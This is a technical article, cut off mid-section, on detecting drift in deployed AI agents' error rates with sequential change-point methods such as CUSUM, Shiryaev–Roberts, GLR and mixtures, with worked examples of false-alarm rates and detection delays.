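# Detecting drift in the performance of deployed AI agents with sequential change-point methods

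## What is monitored, and why repeated checks cause false alarms

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it look things up, call other programs, change records and keep working until a task ends. Companies use agents to answer support requests, write code and process forms. An agent that worked well at launch may later fail more often, perhaps because a supplier has updated the model or because users have begun to ask for different things. A lasting change in the agent's error rate is called drift. Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting such changes as they happen. Its methods process results one at a time, or in small batches, and raise an alarm when the results no longer fit the old error rate. They grew out of factory quality control in the 1920s, and engineers now also apply them to power networks, epidemics and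 earthquakes.

Monitoring is a young practice for AI systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and the views of practitioners at three workshops held by the US standards institute NIST. The obstacles it lists include detecting drift, deciding what level of performance counts as normal, and the lack of reliable verdicts on whether a live system's output was right.

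### From a run to a number

A run is one complete task, from the user's request to the final result. It may involve dozens of steps, but monitoring requires a single verdict on the whole run, called its label. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a run's transcript from its outcome. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

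The simplest label is pass or fail. The error rate is then the probability that a run fails, estimated by the share of recent runs that failed. A team can also give partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a support agent that identifies the customer and the problem but never issues the refund scores higher than one that fails at the first step. Either way, the score depends on the stated criterion for success. Anthropic describes a model that "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the user a better result than the test's designers had foreseen.

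In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes a scheme for monitoring completed interactions. Each interaction consists of the prompt with its context, the response, and any feedback that follows from the user or a tool. A scoring rule reduces each interaction to one number, and the monitor uses the resulting sequence to detect changes in the system's behaviour rather than to judge individual answers. Xie treats this as a problem in statistical process control, the discipline behind the factory control chart. The standards body ASTM (2021) describes the control chart as a way to check continually whether a process still varies within its expected limits. Xie's article is a short discussion piece without data. It sets up the problem but leaves open how well any particular method works on agents.

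The scheme assumes that someone can supply labels, but labels come late, as when a customer disputes a refund weeks after the run. They are also few, because expert review is slow and expensive and, as Anthropic notes, users who volunteer feedback are a small, self-selected group. Many labels come from another model acting as a judge, which also makes mistakes.

### What can change

Most parts of an agent can change without a new release by the team that runs it, and users' requests change too. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) defines an agent as a system whose behaviour can shift with its context, tools, underlying model or environment. The context includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the documents the agent retrieves. The model often belongs to an outside provider, and such providers revise model weights, safety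 policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address used to reach the model (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

The grader should also be monitored, because a stricter judge or a new bug in a test script can change the measured error rate even when the agent hasn't changed. The effect can be large. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, then 95% after staff fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and gave the model a less restrictive harness.

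A change in any of these parts can leave the error rate unchanged. For example, if an update fixes 30 of the 50 runs that used to fail each day and breaks 30 that used to pass, 60 runs have changed but the error rate is the same. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, a change that a monitor tracking only pass and fail would have missed. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing language-model systems safely, measures how often two successive versions respond to the same request with a different kind of action, such as answering, declining or handing over to a person. A value above zero is a reason to look at those requests, but it doesn't prove harm, since the new version may be better.

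Changes in inputs need separate treatment. Machine learning research distinguishes "virtual" drift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from "real" drift, in which the relation between an input and its correct output changes; *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) defines both. Virtual drift can still raise the error rate. For example, an agent that fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones fails 5% of the time overall if one task in six is hard. If hard tasks grow to four in nine, it fails 10% of the time, although it handles each kind of task as well as before. An alarm would be justified in that more users are getting bad results, but rolling back the latest model update would not help.

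Changes also differ in timing. After a sudden change, every run follows the new pattern. A gradual change can mix old and new patterns, as when a provider moves traffic to a new model a few per cent at a time, or it can pass through intermediate stages. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the example of payment fraudsters who move step by step from stolen cards to virtual cards and bots. Some authors reserve the word "incremental" for this stepwise form, while others treat the stepwise form as a kind of gradual drift. Old patterns can also return, for example with the seasons.

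A single odd result is not drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes outliers and noise from the term, and *Test Before You Deploy* likewise separates temporary, reversible dips in performance from silent updates that may be permanent. In the first hours, the error rate alone is not enough to distinguish a temporary problem from a lasting one. For example, a broken payment tool and a worse model both cause a cluster of failures, and the difference becomes visible only once the tool works again.

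### A thousand runs a day

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and fails on 5% of them. At some unknown time, called the change point, its failure rate rises to 10%.

Before the change, the agent fails about 50 times a day. Chance alone gives that count a standard deviation of about 7, so days with 43 or 57 failures are ordinary. After the change, it fails about 100 times a day, which is about seven standard deviations above the old average. If every run were correctly labeled by evening, the daily total would be enough to show the change. Statistical methods are needed when only a fraction of the runs have labels, or when the rise is smaller or slow. If the failure rate rose from 5% to 10% evenly over 50 days, the expected count would increase by only one failure each day, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 7.

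The obvious approach is to run a significance test every evening. The test raises an alarm if, with the failure rate still at 5%, a failure count at least as high as the day's would occur by chance on no more than one day in twenty. This one in twenty is the level of the test, and it matches the agent's failure rate only by coincidence. With all 1,000 labels, the limit is about 62 failures.

A 5% false alarm rate is reasonable for one planned test but too high for a test repeated every day. If nothing has changed and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% over 20 daily tests (1 − 0.95^20) and 79% over 30. This chance approaches certainty as monitoring continues.

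Repeated tests also cause false alarms when the data are pooled. If the team tests all the runs since launch each evening, every test reuses the data of the one before, so the results are similar and the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly, but it still rises. The statistician Klim McPherson analysed this problem for medical trials in 1974. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Testing at a level of 1.07% each time brings the total back to 5%. That correction suits a trial, which has a fixed number of looks, but a deployed agent is monitored with no planned end date.

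Standard tests raise more false alarms when they are repeated more often. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally good AI models, tested on 2,000 items, and recorded how often standard methods declared a difference that did not exist. Two common tests did so in 3.3% and 3.6% of simulations with one planned look, and in 30% and 51% with 200 looks at the same data. The tests were sound, and the repetition alone caused the increase. A procedure designed to remain valid at every look stayed at 1.6%, so continual checking can keep the error rate controlled if the method accounts for the checking from the start.

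Many monitoring tools use a customary threshold instead of a significance level. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census records in which nothing changed. One of them, the population stability index, compares a histogram of the day's inputs with a reference histogram, and by industry custom a value above 0.2 means drift. With 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 on none. Sampling noise caused these false alarms. With ten bars in the histogram and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18 for each input variable, and the data had 14 variables. Singh recommends the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, but the paper's tables show the same number of false alarms with the correction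 as without it.

Agents add their own randomness, since the same agent can pass a task one day and fail it the next. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that reruns a full set of tests every day, treats any new failure as drift, and then automatically repairs the prompt. If the set had 50 tests and an unchanged agent passed each of them 99% of the time, at least one would fail on about 40% of days, so the system would often rewrite a prompt that had nothing wrong with it.

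### False alarms against delay

An alarm is false if it comes before any change has happened. Almost any practical rule will produce one eventually, so statisticians usually judge a rule by its average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. ("Run length" is a quality control term and doesn't refer to an agent's runs.) For a daily test at the 5% level, it is 20 days, which is far too short for a factory. According to lecture notes from Auburn University, false alarms disrupt production and cost a great deal, so the standard control chart accepts a risk of only about 0.27% per check, or one false alarm in roughly 370 checks. In software teams, engineers who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore them or switch them off.

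False alarms trade off against detection delay, which is the number of observations, or the time, between the change point and the alarm. In the running example, each day of delay means about 50 additional failed runs.

For a given rule and supply of data, reducing false alarms means detecting drift later. Suppose people label 100 of the agent's 1,000 daily runs, chosen at random, and the team raises an alarm whenever the day's labels include at least a set number of failures. If runs fail independently, which real runs may not, the binomial distribution gives the following averages.

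| Failures among 100 labels that trigger an alarm | Days until a false alarm, at a 5% failure rate | Days until detection, at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 35 | 1.8 |
| 11 or more | 87 | 2.4 |
| 12 or more | 234 | 3.4 |
| 13 or more | 683 | 5.0 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 13 reduces false alarms from one every five weeks to one in nearly two years. But each time the agent actually gets worse, detection takes about three days longer, which means some 160 extra failures. Statistics can't determine which limit is better, because that depends on how bad a failed run is compared with a wasted investigation.

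Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) illustrate the same conflict in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* with a simulated stream whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, too little to see in a plot. With the alarm threshold at 2, their detector took 60 observations to detect the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner but also set off a false alarm at observation 112. They add that 60 observations take two months if a process is sampled daily and one second if it is sampled 60 times a second. For an agent, the length of this delay depends on how fast labels arrive.

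The daily rule in the table also ignores evidence from earlier days. With the limit at 13, three consecutive days with 12 failures each would raise no alarm, although an agent that still failed 5% of the time would have less than a one in ten million chance of producing three days that bad. CUSUM, which Xie and colleagues used in their illustration, accumulates evidence from one observation to the next.

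## Theory: how CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts trade false alarms against delay

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a running total of evidence that a change has happened. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 in *Continuous inspection schemes*, a paper on quality control. Albert Shiryaev in the early 1960s and S. W. Roberts in 1966 separately developed the closely related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. In their basic form, both methods assume that the error rates before and after the change are known (here 5% and 10%), that runs fail independently, and that every run gets a correct label at once. Few monitoring teams can meet all these conditions, but mathematicians have solved this simple case almost completely, and the solution is a benchmark for methods that assume less.

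### Two running totals

The basic unit of evidence is the likelihood ratio, L. It is how many times more probable an observation is after the change than before it. A failure has probability 0.10 after the change and 0.05 before, so its ratio is 2. For a success, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. The ratios of independent runs multiply, so their logarithms add. In natural logarithms, a failure adds 0.693 to the evidence for a change and a success subtracts 0.054, so about 13 successes cancel one failure.

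If the team suspected that the change had come just before run k, the evidence after n runs would be log L_k + … + log L_n. The team doesn't know k, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. The statistic W_n is this maximum. Computing it doesn't require storing old results. When run n arrives, every existing sum changes by the same amount, log L_n, so the largest one stays the largest. The only new possibility is that no change has happened yet, for which the sum is zero. This gives the recursion

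W_n = max(0, W_(n−1) + log L_n), with W_0 = 0.

CUSUM raises an alarm when W_n reaches a chosen threshold. The reset to zero is essential because, without it, the sum would fall by an average of 0.0167 per run while the agent worked normally, reaching about −167 after 10,000 runs. After a rise to 10%, the sum would then take about 8,000 runs to return to zero.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, R_n, adds up the likelihood ratios for all the possible starting points instead of choosing the largest. Run n multiplies every existing term by L_n and adds one new term, also L_n, for a change just before run n. The recursion is therefore

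R_n = (1 + R_(n−1)) L_n, with R_0 = 0.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) writes CUSUM without logarithms, which makes its resemblance to Shiryaev–Roberts easy to see. CUSUM multiplies L_n by the larger of 1 and the previous value, whereas Shiryaev–Roberts multiplies it by 1 plus the previous value.

The table follows both statistics through ten runs, three of which fail.

| Run | Result | CUSUM, W | Shiryaev–Roberts, R |
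|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | failure | 0.69 | 3.89 |
| 3 | success | 0.64 | 4.64 |
| 4 | success | 0.59 | 5.34 |
| 5 | failure | 1.28 | 12.68 |
| 6 | success | 1.22 | 12.96 |
| 7 | success | 1.17 | 13.23 |
| 8 | failure | 1.86 | 28.45 |
| 9 | success | 1.81 | 27.90 |
| 10 | success | 1.76 | 27.38 |

CUSUM was last at zero after run 1, so if the failure rate changed, it most likely did so at run 2. The results of runs 2 to 10 are about 5.8 times (e^1.76) as probable at a 10% failure rate as at 5%. This is weak evidence of a change, even with three failures in ten runs, because the CUSUM value of 1.76 is below the typical threshold of around 5 to 9.

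When tasks differ in difficulty, each can have its own score. Hospitals face the same problem, because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will have more deaths. As *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* notes, a standard CUSUM may then signal a change in the mix of patients rather than in the surgery. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a pass/fail CUSUM that expresses the change as an odds ratio, which is 2.11 for a rise from 5% to 10%. Suppose a team looks for this odds ratio on both easy and hard tasks, using the earlier agent that fails on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. A failure adds 0.73 on an easy task and 0.55 on a hard one, while a success subtracts 0.02 and 0.20 respectively. With these scores, a shift towards hard tasks doesn't by itself push the total upwards.

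### A guaranteed average run length

While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. This holds for any pair of distributions, because multiplying each ratio by the old probability gives the new probability, and the new probabilities add up to 1.

Given everything seen so far, then, the expected value of R_n is 1 + R_(n−1). The statistic grows by one per run on average, so R_n − n has no tendency to rise or fall. Such a process is called a martingale, and it models a fair game. A gambler can't gain an advantage in a fair game by choosing when to quit, provided that the expected length of play is finite and some technical conditions hold. The alarm is a rule for quitting, so if it comes at run T, the expected value of R_T − T is still zero, and R_T and T have the same expected value. The alarm is triggered only when R_n reaches the threshold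 A, so R_T is at least A. The expected time to a false alarm, the ARL, is therefore also at least A. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) gives this argument in one line.

The same guarantee holds for CUSUM. The largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum, so a CUSUM with threshold log A never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts with threshold A, and its ARL is also at least A. Gary Lorden proved this bound differently in 1971, and *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, goes through his argument. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new one-sided test at every run and stopping as soon as the evidence in any of them reaches the threshold. If each test has at most a probability α of ever raising a false alarm, the ARL of the whole collection is at least 1/α. A threshold of log 10,000, or about 9.21, is therefore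 enough for an ARL of at least 10,000 runs.

At 1,000 runs a day, an ARL of 10,000 means a false alarm every ten days on average, but the intervals vary widely. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that the waiting time is roughly exponential when observations are independent and the threshold is high. The chance of a false alarm is then about 10% in the first 1,000 runs and 63% in the first 10,000. When observations depend on each other, the waiting time can follow a different distribution, and the ARL may be a poor summary of the risk. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe a stricter alternative to the ARL, which limits the chance of a false alarm within any fixed-length window of observations.

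### How long detection takes

After the change, the CUSUM total tends to rise. Its average gain per run is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, the mean log likelihood ratio under the new error rate:

D = 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = 0.0207.

At that pace the total needs 9.21/0.0207, or about 446 runs, to climb from zero to the threshold. In general,

detection delay ≈ log(ARL) / D.

During those 446 runs the agent fails about 45 times, compared with 22 at the old rate. If the failure rate rises to 20% and the team has designed the CUSUM for that rate, a failure adds 1.386, a success subtracts 0.172, and D is 0.140, so the delay is about 66 runs. For a rise to 7%, the delay is about 2,400 runs. Small rises take disproportionately long to detect because D grows roughly with the square of the rise.

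False alarms, by contrast, can be made much rarer with little added delay. Making them ten times rarer means raising the threshold by log 10, or 2.30, which takes about 111 more runs to accumulate. A team could go from one false alarm every ten days to one every hundred days, with about six extra failures each time the agent really gets worse. This is because delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the chance that ordinary bad luck will carry the total that far shrinks exponentially.

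No other rule can improve on this formula in the limit of rare false alarms. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) proposed simple rules that are asymptotically optimal. The proof combines the upper bound above with a lower bound of log γ / D on the worst-case delay of any rule with an ARL of at least γ. The lower bound holds up to a relative error that vanishes as γ grows, but this error can be large at the ARLs teams use.

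### What "optimal" means

No rule is fastest for every possible change point, so each optimality theorem depends on how one averages the delay. Shiryaev's Bayesian criterion treats the change point as random, with the same small chance of a change before each run, and minimises the average delay subject to a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution* summarises Shiryaev's 1963 result that the best rule is to stop as soon as the probability that the change has already happened exceeds a fixed level. This probability is a simple function of a statistic almost identical to R_n, and the two coincide as the chance of a change per run goes to zero. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the probability of a change would be about 0.3% after the ten runs in the table and would reach roughly one half when R_n reached 10,000.

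Lorden's criterion needs no such prior. It sets a minimum ARL and minimises the expected delay for the worst possible change point, following the worst possible history. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the total at zero just as the change happens, since a higher total would tend to reach the threshold sooner. Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal under this criterion in the limit as the required ARL grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that for any finite required ARL, a CUSUM whose threshold gives exactly that ARL has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule that meets the requirement.

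Lorden's criterion takes the worst case over the histories before the change, which may seem too pessimistic. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, kept the worst change point but averaged over those histories, so the resulting delay is never larger than Lorden's. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's criterion for practical work. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), however, gives Lorden's criterion a natural interpretation by deriving it from a model in which the timing of the change may depend on the data so far. That model could apply to an agent whose operators release a risky update because the past week went well.

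The 2011 review gives no general exact solution to Pollak's problem. Pollak's rule starts the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic at a random value instead of zero, and the gap between its worst delay and the minimum shrinks to zero as the ARL grows. A version that starts from a carefully chosen fixed value does equally well in the limit and is easier to use.

The plain Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal when the team restarts the monitor after every false alarm and the change comes only after a long time. Monitoring a deployed agent is closer to this situation than to a single worst case. According to *Beyond boundaries*, *A Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) found that CUSUM was faster when the change came early and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when it came late. Both have the same first-order delay, so choosing a good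 threshold matters more than choosing between them.

### Calculating the threshold exactly

In the running example, setting the CUSUM threshold to log(ARL) makes it far too high. A target ARL of 10,000 runs gives a threshold of 9.21, but the true ARL at that threshold is about 780,000 runs.

A formula in *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022) explains the gap. It divides the path of the CUSUM total into excursions, which start at zero and end when the total returns to zero or reaches the threshold. The ARL is the average length of an excursion divided by the chance that it ends in an alarm. The ARL must therefore be at least 10,000 if an excursion lasts at least one run and has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in an alarm. At a 5% failure rate, the average excursion actually lasts 3.1 runs and has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of ending in an alarm.

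The chance is so low mainly because most excursions end with their first run, a success. Overshoot also contributes. Only a failure can push the total over the threshold, and each failure adds 0.693 at once, so the total usually lands some way above the threshold and the evidence at an alarm is stronger than required. For Shiryaev–Roberts, overshoot is the main reason the ARL exceeds the simple bound. The ARL is about A/ζ, where ζ is a constant between 0 and 1. Here ζ is about 0.79, so a threshold of 10,000 gives an ARL of about 12,700. The bound is therefore quite accurate for Shiryaev–Roberts, but it is off by a factor of 78 for CUSUM.

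A Markov chain gives the exact value. The next CUSUM total depends only on the present total and the next result, so the calculation needs only the probabilities of moving between possible totals. Brook and Evans introduced this approach in 1972. For continuous measurements, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) divides the range below the threshold into equal intervals and represents each by its midpoint. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) instead describes rounding the total to a finite set of values at every step, which makes the calculation exact for the rounded chart.

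Pass/fail data suit rounding well. A failure moves the total 12.8 times as far as a success, so let a failure add 13 points and a success subtract 1. Suppose the alarm comes at 95 points. The total then has 95 possible values below the threshold, from 0 to 94. Let a(x) be the expected number of further runs until an alarm when the total is x. While the failure rate is 5%,

a(x) = 1 + 0.05 a(x + 13) + 0.95 a(max(0, x − 1)),

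with a(x) = 0 from 95 points upwards. The 1 counts the next run, and the other terms cover its two possible results. Writing this equation for each value of x gives 95 linear equations in 95 unknowns, which a computer solves in an instant. The matrix method in *Effect of the measurement errors on one-sided Synthetic-RZ control charts* (2026) works in the same way, with a table of the transition probabilities among all the states that don't trigger an alarm.

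For a total of zero, the solution is an ARL of about 10,500 runs. Replacing 0.05 and 0.95 with 0.10 and 0.90 gives a detection delay of about 205 runs, less than half the 446 runs from the first-order formula at practically the same ARL. The formula still gives the right effect of changing the ARL, since a tenfold increase again adds about 111 runs to the delay. But a team that set the threshold to log(ARL) would wait about 200 runs longer than necessary and get more protection against false alarms than it had asked for.

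Simulation can also estimate the ARL, including for complicated rules. A program generates results at the old failure rate, records when the first alarm comes, and averages over many repetitions. The waiting times are roughly exponential, so their standard deviation is about as large as their mean, and estimating the ARL to within about 1% takes some 10,000 simulated streams.

### Simpler charts

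Many teams use simpler rules than CUSUM. The oldest is the Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s. It judges each batch of results separately. The daily count of failures among 100 labels is one example. It ignores earlier days, and it is slow because nobody learns anything until the period ends. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* points out this delay for surgical data.

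The table compares the daily count, at limits of 10, 11, 12 and 13 failures, to a CUSUM with the same ARL. The failure rate again rises from 5% to 10%.

| ARL, in labels | Delay with the daily count, in labels | Delay with CUSUM, in labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 180 | 155 |
| 8,700 | 240 | 195 |
| 23,400 | 340 | 240 |
| 68,300 | 500 | 295 |

CUSUM's advantage is modest when false alarms are frequent and grows as they become rarer. The comparison somewhat favours the daily count, because the change is set exactly at the start of a day. The CUSUM figures are for its least favourable start, with the total at zero.

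Shewhart charts do better with large changes, where one batch is enough to detect the change. Wang and Xie cite work showing that these charts are optimal when the aim is to maximise the probability of detection rather than to minimise the average delay.

A moving window updates the failure count after every run, so there is no wait for the end of the day. According to *Exponentially weighted moving average—Moving average charts for monitoring the process mean*, a 2004 study by Khoo found that a moving-average chart was more efficient than a Shewhart chart at detecting changes in the share of defective items. But the window's length is hard to choose. In a window of 100 runs, 5 failures are normal and chance alone often produces 8. A window of 1,000 runs is much less noisy, but after a change it still contains mostly old runs. If the limit were 73 failures, the expected count would take 460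 runs to reach it after the failure rate rose from 5% to 10%. A rise to 20% would call for a much shorter window. CUSUM doesn't require choosing a length because it in effect considers every possible window at once.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent runs more weight without cutting off older ones. Each new value is 1 − λ times the old value plus λ times the latest result, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With λ = 0.01, a run loses half its weight after 69 more runs. λ plays the same role as the length of a window. The EWMA is easy to explain to colleagues because it estimates the current failure rate.

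An EWMA can compete with CUSUM in practice. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* simulated how long different charts would take to detect an increase in unnecessary bone scans. On average, the EWMA took 5.5 quarters, a pass/fail CUSUM 6.7, and a Shewhart chart 23.0. This doesn't contradict Moustakides' theorem, which concerns worst-case delay at an equal ARL for a CUSUM that uses the correct error rates. Outside those conditions, either method may detect a change sooner. The Shewhart chart's much longer delay fits the theory, because the EWMA and CUSUM both carry evidence over from one period to the next.

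### When the assumed new rate is wrong

A team rarely knows how much the failure rate will rise. If it designs a CUSUM to detect a rise from 5% to 10% but the rate rises to r instead, the CUSUM statistic gains an average of 0.747r − 0.054 per run. With the threshold at 9.21, the first-order delay after a rise to 20% is about 97 runs, compared with 66 for a CUSUM designed for 20%. After a rise to 8%, it is about 1,600 runs, compared with 1,140 for a CUSUM designed for 8%.

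Below a failure rate of about 7.2%, the average gain is negative. The total then keeps falling back to zero even though the agent has become worse, and only a chance cluster of failures can set off an alarm. Wang and Xie state the general condition that the log likelihood ratio must be negative on average before the change and positive after it.

Designing for too large a rise is therefore the more dangerous mistake. A CUSUM designed for 20% has its break-even point at 11%, so a rise to 10%, which doubles the number of failed runs, would leave its total drifting downwards. One designed for 10% would catch a rise to 20% with a delay of only about 30 runs. This favours designing for the smallest rise that would justify an investigation. A team can also run several CUSUMs, each designed for a different new rate, or let the method estimate the new rate as results come in. The baseline of 5% is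 also an estimate, and if the agent's normal failure rate is higher, false alarms will come more often than the calculated ARL suggests.

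## Theory: detection when the error rates are unknown

A CUSUM needs two error rates, here 5% and 10%, but in practice the first is an estimate and the second is a guess. The team may also not know which runs the change will affect. Statisticians have methods for each of these unknowns, but these methods detect changes later, need more labels or raise more false alarms. Unless stated otherwise, the delays below come from the first-order formula with a threshold of 10,000 (natural logarithm 9.21), so they are longer than an exactly calculated threshold would give.

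### An unknown new rate

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) method estimates the new failure rate from the results. For every possible change point, it takes the share of failures since that point as the new rate and computes the log likelihood ratio. The GLR statistic is the largest of these values. With pass/fail labels, each value equals the number of runs since the suspected change times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed share and the baseline. If 20 of the latest 200 runs failed, the value for those runs is 200 × 0.0207, or 4.1.

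The method overstates the evidence because it fits the new failure rate to the same runs it uses as evidence. A single run shows this when the baseline failure rate is 5%. If the run fails, the best-fitting new rate is 100%, which makes the failure 20 times as probable as it is under the baseline. If the run succeeds, the best fit is no increase, and the likelihood ratio is 1. While the failure rate stays at 5%, the ratio averages 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95, whereas an ordinary likelihood ratio averages exactly 1. The simple proof that the ARL is at least as large as the threshold therefore fails, and the team has to find a higher threshold by simulation or further theory.

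GLR also needs more computing than CUSUM, because each new run changes the estimate for every possible change point. Wang and Xie describe a version that searches only a recent window. In the limit of rare false alarms, this restriction doesn't reduce performance if the window is at least log(ARL)/D runs long, where D is calculated for the smallest rise of interest. For a rise to 7%, that is about 2,400 runs. An adaptive CUSUM needs even less computing. It estimates the new rate from earlier runs and uses that estimate to score only the next run. Because the estimate is fixed before the next result arrives, the likelihood ratio again averages 1.

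A mixture avoids estimation. The team lists candidate rates in advance, such as 7%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30%, runs a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each, and raises an alarm when the average of the five statistics reaches 10,000. Before any change, each statistic grows by one per run on average, so their average does too, and the ARL is still at least 10,000. The average must reach 10,000 by the time any one of the five reaches 50,000, so not knowing the rate adds at most log 5, or 1.61, to the original log threshold of 9.21.

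| New failure rate | Delay if designed for exactly this rate, in runs | Delay if designed for 10% | Delay with five candidates, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,400 | no steady rise towards the threshold | 2,900 |
| 10% | 450 | 450 | 520 |
| 20% | 66 | 97 | 77 |

This is a worthwhile tradeoff for a team that can't predict the size of the rise. The true rate may fall between two candidates, but Shin and colleagues give a bound that covers every rate in a range. For new rates from 7% to 30%, the 9.21 in the delay formula becomes about 14.4, and the main term of the guaranteed delay after a rise to 10% grows from 446 to about 700 runs.

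Shin and colleagues also measured how much delay results from not knowing the new value, in a simulation with 5,000 repetitions, an ARL of 500 and a probability that rose from 0.5 to 0.6. A CUSUM given the new value had a worst average delay of 91 observations. GLR, given only that the new value lay between 0.51 and 0.99, had a worst average delay of 124. Their mixture of Shiryaev–Roberts statistics was given the same range and used a threshold of 500 without calibration. It performed well overall, and for late changes it was often faster than the CUSUM. This is compatible with the CUSUM's optimality, which concerns only the worst change point.

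### An uncertain baseline

Mistakes in the baseline are more dangerous because they weaken the protection against false alarms. Suppose a team finds 20 failures in a calibration set of 400 labeled runs. The estimated failure rate is 5%, with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 1.1 percentage points. The team then uses the chart from the previous section, which adds 13 points for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success, and signals an alarm at 95. The table gives the chart's actual ARL for several true failure rates compatible with the calibration data.

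| True normal failure rate | ARL, in runs | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 114,000 | 16 weeks |
| 5.0% | 10,500 | 10 days |
| 6.1% | 2,100 | 2 days |
| 7.2% | 730 | 18 hours |

About one team in six gets an estimate at least one standard error too low, and those teams get false alarms at least five times as often as planned. An estimate that is too high makes false alarms rare, but it also makes true alarms rare, because the total hardly rises even when an agent's failure rate has nearly doubled, from 3.9% to 7.2%.

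Quality engineers have long known of this problem. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) points out that when a team estimates the baseline, the ARL is random because it depends on which calibration set the team drew. A threshold that gives the right ARL on average over many calibration sets can therefore be badly wrong for a particular one, and a few sets with very long ARLs can hide many with ARLs that are too short. The paper uses resampling to choose a threshold that will probably meet the target for the baseline in use.

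*Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) reaches similar conclusions for charts that monitor variability. Even with limits wide enough to keep the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 samples at 25%, smaller calibration sets made very early false alarms more likely. That 25% corresponded to an ARL of about 3,450 with a known baseline and about 6,800 with an estimated one, so a team that looked only at the ARL would have expected false alarms about half as often from the second chart.

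More calibration data would help, but the amount required can be large. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* compared 25, 50 and 100 calibration subgroups in simulations and found that a firm guarantee required at least 100. That study used continuous measurements, which carry more information than pass/fail labels with few failures. To reduce the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point, the team in the example would need about 7,600 labeled runs, which is more than a week of the agent's entire traffic.

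Another option is to use the upper confidence limit of the estimated failure rate as the baseline. For 20 failures in 400 runs, an approximate 95% upper limit is 6.8%. A CUSUM for a rise from 6.8% to 10% keeps its ARL guarantee at any true rate up to 6.8%, but it takes about 1,300 runs to detect a rise to 10%, instead of 446 with a 5% baseline. The lack of calibration labels therefore adds about 850 runs of delay each time the agent gets worse.

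### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

The safe baseline works because it guarantees that the likelihood ratio won't grow on average while the agent is normal. This guarantee is enough even when the exact starting rate is unknown. Thinking in terms of gambling makes it easier to see which statistics have this guarantee.

A bettor starts with $1 and bets on each run at odds that are fair if 5% of runs fail. A dollar on failure returns $20 if the run fails, and a dollar on success returns about $1.05 if it succeeds. Before each run, the bettor puts 10% of the money on failure and 90% on success. A failure then doubles the money (0.10 × 20), and a success multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95). These are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 5% to 10%, so the bettor's wealth measures the evidence for that rise.

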